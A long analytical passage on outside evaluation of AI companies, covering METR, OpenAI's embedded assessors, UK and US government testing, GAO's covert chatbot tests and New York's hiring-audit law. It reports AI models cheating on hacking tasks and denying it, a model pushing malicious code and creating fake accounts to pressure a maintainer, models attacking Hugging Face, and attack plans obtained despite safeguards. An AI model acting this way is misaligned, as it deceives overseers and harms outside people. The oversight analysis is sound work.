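If any company did leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is. If ten companies joined such an exercise, three received damaging private reports, and two of those three left, the public report would cover eight companies, only one of which had a serious problem. Readers would conclude that about 12% of the companies had such a problem, when the true figure was 30%. Every sentence in the report could still be accurate, including the statement about redactions, because the worst evidence would belong to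 companies that the report does not mention.

Readers would also be unable to tell the two that left from companies that had never taken part, much as sellers with bad results can pass as untested in Dye's model. For example, the public report does not cover xAI. Readers can't tell from its absence from the list of participants whether it left, declined or was never invited, so treating that absence as a bad sign would be unfair.

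A company's decision to stay is a mildly good sign, because a company with a terrible private report would have had more reason to leave. But the option to leave silently could have softened the report even if no company used it. METR wanted all four companies to take part, and each could withdraw without public consequences if METR pressed too hard over a redaction. METR cites the silent exit as an example of how its need for good relations shaped the pilot.

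The companies' right to withdraw can only have softened the report so much. A company had to give up that right before it saw the public draft, so it could not withdraw because it disliked METR's final wording. The conclusions were also unflattering, since METR said that agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to go rogue on a small scale. Without the right to withdraw, there may have been no report at all. METR was asking competitors to reveal secrets in a process that none of them had tried before, and some might have refused if they could not leave quietly.

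METR could make a future report easier to interpret by publishing how many companies began the exercise and how many left, without naming them. Readers could then take the missing results into account, although with only five or six participants, they might guess which companies had left.

The November assessment at Anthropic shows why it is useful to disclose that a company has withdrawn from a check. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it, and METR said so publicly. Anthropic presumably knew the split all along, so it may have expected an embarrassing result, but it could equally have worried about secrecy or staff time. Readers cannot tell the reason from the disclosure, but they learn that nobody outside Anthropic has verified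 the split, and they can ask the company about it.

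## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dispute over access and publication

METR's work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 was an early case of embedded assessment, in which an outside evaluator's staff work within an AI company and can use its internal systems and records. On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access. By December, evaluators were publicly disputing whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

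### The September pledges and the talks that followed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to give outside evaluators access to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

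Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company that developed it, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model or how staff respond to a warning.

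A month after the pledges, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two unnamed people who knew about the private talks. It adds that the discussions changed quickly, so the companies' early demands may differ from the terms they finally accepted.

According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators' staff might take trade secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since a few details about training could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But if the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and few others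 could replace it. An employee who watched the assessors would also learn which problems they were looking into, and colleagues might speak less freely in front of that employee.

OpenAI had already stated some of its conditions in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that the company published on 22 September. They give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and let the developer request redactions. A delay protects users if the assessor has found a way around a safeguard. It is harder to justify if the assessor has found a badly designed test, because nobody can exploit that. The assessor's report should also describe the problem as it was first found, or the company's original work will look better than it was, as happened in METR's first review of Anthropic.

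A right to request redactions doesn't by itself break either company's promise, because an assessor can have the final say over its conclusions even if the company removes a paragraph on training methods. But companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters. Redactions can also be extensive, as they were in METR's November study of Anthropic.

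### The November pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The four are examining whether OpenAI's models behave as their developers intend during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice if they did not.

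Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The entry on METR's pay comes from a general statement in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

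| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did its tests miss anything? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception? | What can the inner workings of models reveal about problems in training? |
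| Duration | Four months, with six staff | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | The inner workings of models |
| Pay | — | METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | — |
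| Redaction rights | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | — |
| Who receives the full report | — | — | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. METR can set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it must stay within the access and resources it agreed with OpenAI. The choice of run is reassuring because a company that must hand over its largest run cannot pick one it already knows to be free of problems. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

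Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer should not count it as a fourth independent opinion on them.

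### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has the assignment most relevant to anyone who must rely on unpublished tests. It will review the evaluations that OpenAI runs on models after the later stages of training, and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly). If Transluce finds these tests poor, buyers will have reason to doubt the favourable results OpenAI reports from them.

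For six weeks, Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, examine many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and try some of their own tests on the models. They can request more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce states that the access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

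The agreement covers "select" evaluations. If OpenAI selects them, it could choose its best tests, and a favourable review would not apply to the rest. Transluce could reduce this problem by publishing how many alignment evaluations OpenAI runs and how many of them Transluce reviewed. The buyer in Milgrom's model needs this information, which most buyers of AI systems don't have.

OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to do this before letting outsiders read its source code or training records, but OpenAI could also use the power to keep out a well-informed critic. Transluce has promised to disclose refused requests for access, and it would be useful if it also published the number of staff OpenAI rejected.

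Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The second restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

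The second restriction is more serious because it removes the conclusion as well as the evidence. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed this, the public report could describe only how the tests performed on released models. Even a statement that the restrictions had affected Transluce's conclusions would not tell readers whether the missing results were good or bad. This may matter little to a bank that buys a released model, but someone worried about OpenAI's internal models would learn almost nothing about them.

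The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions to the committee. This is better than sending the findings only to the managers whose tests are under review. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The committee may be able to act on the findings at OpenAI in the same way, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it had.

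In its final report, Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. If other assessors use the same standard, readers will be able to compare their access and independence without interpreting four differently worded agreements. But an assessor can describe its conditions using AEF-1 without meeting the standard. AEF-1 is also better for identifying weak reviews than for certifying strong ones, because an assessment that meets every minimum condition may still be too narrow to answer a buyer's question.

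Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details.

### What employees may tell the assessors

Interviews can be among the most useful parts of an assessment because documents rarely record everything staff know about a model. Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

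Suppose an engineer mentions that part of the monitoring was off for a week. If Apollo had access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal.

The rule has some advantages, because an employee can be mistaken and the company can later be held to a formal statement, like the answers on METR's assurance checklist. But a request for confirmation may reveal who talked. An employee who realises this may say nothing, in which case the rule limits what the assessors can find as well as what they can publish.

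Apollo cannot talk freely to everyone at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Employees whom managers have left off the list are therefore the least able to raise concerns with Apollo in private.

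Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Messages written before an assessment began would be especially valuable, because nobody wrote them with an assessor in mind. They also contain a lot of private and irrelevant material, so OpenAI has a fair reason not to open all of them, but the company could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss safety tests.

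OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. Around the end of September, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the organisation.

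METR soon became part of the dispute. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days after its models attacked Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". He answered that talking to METR was his job.

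OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's defence of the firings.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's findings. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that nobody had prepared for an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies that existed.

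The other two cases are different. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had been working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

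Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The letter is detailed, but the people who wrote it have an obvious stake in the dispute. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would confirm or refute their account, possibly because of privacy or the prospect of a lawsuit.

Employees who take a concern to an outside evaluator probably have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, said California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, and reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were justified. An embedded assessor works in the company's offices but still belongs to a private organisation, so an employee who confides in one without permission may be taking the same risk.

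Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The approved list in Apollo's agreement partly does this by giving listed employees permission to talk, which is safer than relying on unwritten customs. But Korbak and colleagues also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors much less access. The pilot offers less than Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found its conditions unacceptable. It is not known whether the dismissals had anything to do with those conditions.

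### Apollo's complaint

In early December, Apollo said its access was narrower still. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training".

OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said the company was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

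The November announcement partly supports both sides. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and records for the first stage, which gives it wide discretion, and Chen's reference to initial access suggests that more might follow. But OpenAI had also promised multiple models, both public and unreleased, along with safety test results and records from its monitoring systems. Most readers would have expected much more from that list than one part of one model's training.

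The scope matters because Apollo planned to examine four claims, including the claim that models have not worked against their developers during internal use. Training records alone cannot settle that claim, even if six people study them carefully for four months. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had said before this dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

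Apollo had insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the scope of that work stays narrow, readers of its reports will at least know. Evolv's customers got no such explanation from the centre that tested its scanners. Chen's reaction also suggests that an evaluator that speaks up during a negotiation may strain the relationship its access depends on. Apollo spoke up anyway, which counts in favour of its independence.

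As of 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating. The outcome will affect both Apollo's reports and OpenAI's case against government-led oversight, which is partly that outside organisations like Apollo can do the checking.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced its own arrangements two days after the Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

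Anthropic's arrangement appears closer to the September pledges on access than OpenAI's pilot is. Anthropic calls the access "employee-like", while Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not. METR's November study also shows that the arrangement can produce an unwelcome finding. But Anthropic still controls what the assessors may examine. For example, it dropped METR's check of how it divides its computing power.

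Accenture's role raises the older problem of evaluators being paid by the companies they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include testing models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

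Accenture is less likely than a small non-profit to depend on one client. But it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology. To apply Anthropic's rule against financial dependence to Accenture, a buyer would need to know how much Anthropic pays it for evaluations and whether the two companies do other business together.

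### Which restrictions do the most damage

Limits on scope can do more harm than redactions, which have attracted much of the attention. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that the flaw is equally likely to have arisen in any of five parts of the model's development. An assessor who examines the part where the flaw arose finds it 80% of the time.

If the assessor can examine only one of five parts but publishes all the evidence, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 26%. If the assessor can examine all five parts but publishes only a conclusion, and the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance it would give the model a clean report whatever it found, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 11%. The narrow, fully published report would be better evidence only if the buyer thought there was more than an 80% chance that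 the other assessor would give a clean report regardless of its findings.

By this reasoning, the most damaging terms at OpenAI are those that determine which training runs, tests and records the assessors see, and which employees they can question freely. Transluce's six-week limit is also one of these terms, because the team may run out of time and leave things unexamined. An honest assessor can disclose these gaps, but the report will still lack the missing evidence.

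OpenAI's right to request redactions mostly limits what readers can check. This does more harm when the evidence is open to several interpretations, as much of it was in METR's November study. Like redactions, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models doesn't limit what the assessors know, but it withholds their conclusions from readers as well as the evidence. OpenAI could relax the ban without revealing how those models work by letting Transluce state whether the company's tests had missed a serious problem in any of them.

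## Government testing in Britain and the United States

Apollo Research and Transluce can examine only what OpenAI agrees to show them. Governments have more power over AI companies than a non-profit does, and they can also use their own secret information. Britain and the United States both test leading models before release, but companies have mostly supplied those models voluntarily. The British government tells the public much more about its testing than the American government does.

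### What a state tester can add

A government tester does not need the vendor's money, so, unlike an auditor in Gujarat, it can report bad news without losing a paying client. AISI, the British institute, argues that this independence also matters when a tester decides which risks to look for.

Governments also have sensitive information about potential attackers that companies lack, and this information is often needed to work out how an AI system could contribute to an attack. A company might test whether its model can explain a procedure from a textbook, while an intelligence agency might know which step a particular group has failed at and test whether the model can help with that step. Publishing such a test would reveal what the government knows, so the findings that only a state can produce are also among the hardest for outsiders to check.

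AISI designs its own tests. It said in 2024 that it documents the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claims it expects to make before it starts work on a model. This makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result, although readers would have to see the plan to confirm that the report followed it.

To measure a model's full abilities, AISI asks the developer for much more than a customer gets: a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, and the developer's own test results. It also wants to keep its methods private from the developer, for example through a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests.

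### What AISI publishes

Companies give AISI this access by agreement, and they learn more from the tests than the public does. AISI can tell a developer exactly which attacks got past the developer's safeguards, so the company can fix the weaknesses. Within the institute, each company and each pre-release test has a code name, and only staff who need the details get them. In 2024 AISI was still working out what to tell developers about findings that touched on national security, so developers may not learn everything AISI finds.

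Much of what is made public is research on one problem across several models. In July 2026, for example, AISI reported that all five leading models it tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The December study by Taylor and colleagues, another example, uses pre-release tests to track how hard models are to monitor. Such research gives a bank good reason not to trust an AI agent's own account of its work, whoever made the agent. It is less helpful for choosing between vendors, especially when AISI uses a code name for a model, as it did with DERWENT.

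AISI sometimes names a model, even when the incident is embarrassing for the institute. During AISI's hacking evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to people outside the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. It published an incident report, then an account of how it had made its test environment more secure, and in October an investigation of why the model had behaved this way. Anthropic did its own analysis, which readers can compare with AISI's.

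AISI named Mythos 5 even though doing so could have annoyed a company whose cooperation it needs, which is some evidence that the institute is candid. But outsiders cannot tell how many other findings it has kept private.

### The models Britain did not receive

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the American government to extend access. That did not explain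 why an allied government's testers could not be among the first to see the model. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1.

The dispute widened to OpenAI later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House.

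A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but the reports are less clear about OpenAI.

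The official's reason has some merit for models that are good at hacking, because defenders need time to fix weaknesses before more people can exploit them. But AISI was asking for access as a tester, under strict security. Its most thorough tests take several weeks, so if it had to wait for the Americans to finish, it might have no time left before the release.

Customers who could not buy Mythos 5.1 were also worse off, because Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has the same underlying model. AISI could still test Fable 5.1 after its release, but only with the safeguards on.

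*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models. That would have been a loss for the public as well as for AISI, because the US government had not published the rules for its reviews.

The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that companies could again give AISI early access. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI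 and Anthropic models before release*). AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so access seems to have resumed.

A buyer who knows only that AISI did not test a model cannot tell whether the reason is innocent or worrying. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result in September, and the White House's request is a plausible explanation.

### The secret American framework

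AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the American government review their models before release.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on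 1 July. Anthropic's competitors may therefore not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and had sued by early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) judges in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

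In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that AI companies receive for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" under the framework
- the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

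The government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes one entry as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions that cover classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged communications. The last exemption mainly protects drafts and advice, so it would be an odd basis for withholding a final policy. The exemption for classified material will probably be much harder for Protect Democracy to overcome.

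A government has good reasons to hide the details of a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, but weaker reasons to hide the procedure, such as which models are tested, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. Companies that take part presumably know at least some of the terms, so the secrecy mainly affects everyone else.

The value of a government review to a buyer depends heavily on what happens after a bad result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and that a government review would find it 80% of the time. If the government always makes the company fix what it finds before release, the chance that the released model has the flaw falls to 6%. If companies fix only half of the flaws the government finds, the chance is 18%. If the government only records its findings for its own use, the chance stays at 30%. As long as the framework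 is secret, a buyer cannot tell which case is closest to the truth, so a vendor's statement that the government reviewed its model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre were informally answering to an office of the White House. A tester that takes no money from vendors can still face pressure from its own government, which has a political and economic interest in the success of American AI companies, though this does not mean that anyone has altered a result.

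### A published evaluation of DeepSeek

The same centre, CAISI, has published a detailed evaluation of named models. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and gave figures for their failures. When testers used a common jailbreak, for example, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

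DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them or publish the results. Other researchers can rerun the public benchmarks on the same models. An American company with an unreleased model, by contrast, has secrets to protect and can set conditions in return for access.

Politics may also contribute to the contrast, alongside commercial secrecy. The American government gains politically from publicising a Chinese competitor's weaknesses, which gives it a reason to report selectively. The DeepSeek evaluation partly addresses this problem by including figures for American models, but those figures come from models already on the market, not from confidential pre-release reviews.

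### Congress's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking their vendors. Usage statistics showed that these were the four most popular AI platforms that April.

After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each platform to one of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026). GAO tested two platforms on each scenario, for four results in all.

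GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO noted that the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

In each test, the platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO still got a plan. A vendor that tests only single requests could have counted those first refusals as successes, even though real attackers can keep trying.

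Covert testing avoids many of the problems that affect METR and the other assessors. The companies could not prepare for the tests, limit their scope or withdraw when they went badly. GAO also tested the products customers were using, and it does not need the companies' goodwill to test them again. A covert test looks more like ordinary use, which may make a model less likely to behave unusually well, although the model could still identify the requests as a possible test.

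The tests were too few to show how often such attempts succeed. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 47%. The results also cannot be used to rank the platforms, because each faced only one scenario. GAO identified the platforms in its results only by the letters A to D. This withheld little useful information, since all four produced a plan, but buyers would have wanted to know the platform's name if only one had refused.

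Four tests of this kind also cannot measure how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could have found with a search engine. AISI measures this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. A plan that experts consider feasible may still fail if the person attempting it lacks the necessary skill or materials.

The results were also old by the time GAO published them on 18 November, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had since released several new models. GAO could repeat its covert tests on each new product, but only after the product is on the market. A government still has to get the model from its developer to find flaws before release.

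## Laws and pledges that require reports or audits

A government can order companies to have AI systems tested and to publish the results, rather than testing the systems itself. New York City was the first to do this for commercial software, with a law on hiring tools that it began enforcing in July 2023. Researchers and state officials have since measured how many employers published an audit and how well the city checked them. The laws on the most capable AI models are too new for anyone to have measured their effects in the same way, but they could have some of the same weaknesses.

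### What New York City requires of hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that uses AI or statistics to score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often leads to further scrutiny.

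The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must publish a summary of the audit with its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

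An auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a significant financial interest in either company, or have helped develop or use the tool. But the city does not approve auditors, and employers choose their own, as the factories in Gujarat did.

The rules also give employers and auditors a lot of freedom over the data. An employer that contributes its own records may rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data, even if the others hire for quite different jobs. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They also leave applicants of unknown sex or race out of the ratios and report only how many there are, so if many people decline to answer, the true ratio could fall on the other side of 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what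 evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Even a careful audit is narrow, because the law does not require auditors to check whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants, or whether it picks good workers.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search for the required documents as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

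The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers can send them to applicants privately. Employers must post audit summaries online, however, and few more appeared over the following year. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a crowd-sourced tracker had recorded 25 companies with posted audits by September 2024, two of which had since taken theirs down.

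The published results were very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. They cannot prove that employers hid bad audits, but the published results are much what one would expect if employers had.

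The penalties give employers little reason to publish a bad result. A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $547,500. If the city caught one in 20 of the employers that failed to publish and fined each the maximum for a full year, not publishing would cost an employer about $27,000 on average. A published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. A lawyer who considers only the client's legal costs might well advise against publishing.

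### Why a missing audit proves so little

The law applies only when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses identical software, depending on how each makes its hiring decisions, which outsiders cannot see.

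Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, although it still used them elsewhere.

An employer without a published audit may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law does not cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a bad result. Researchers can therefore count the employers that obeyed the law but not those that broke it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

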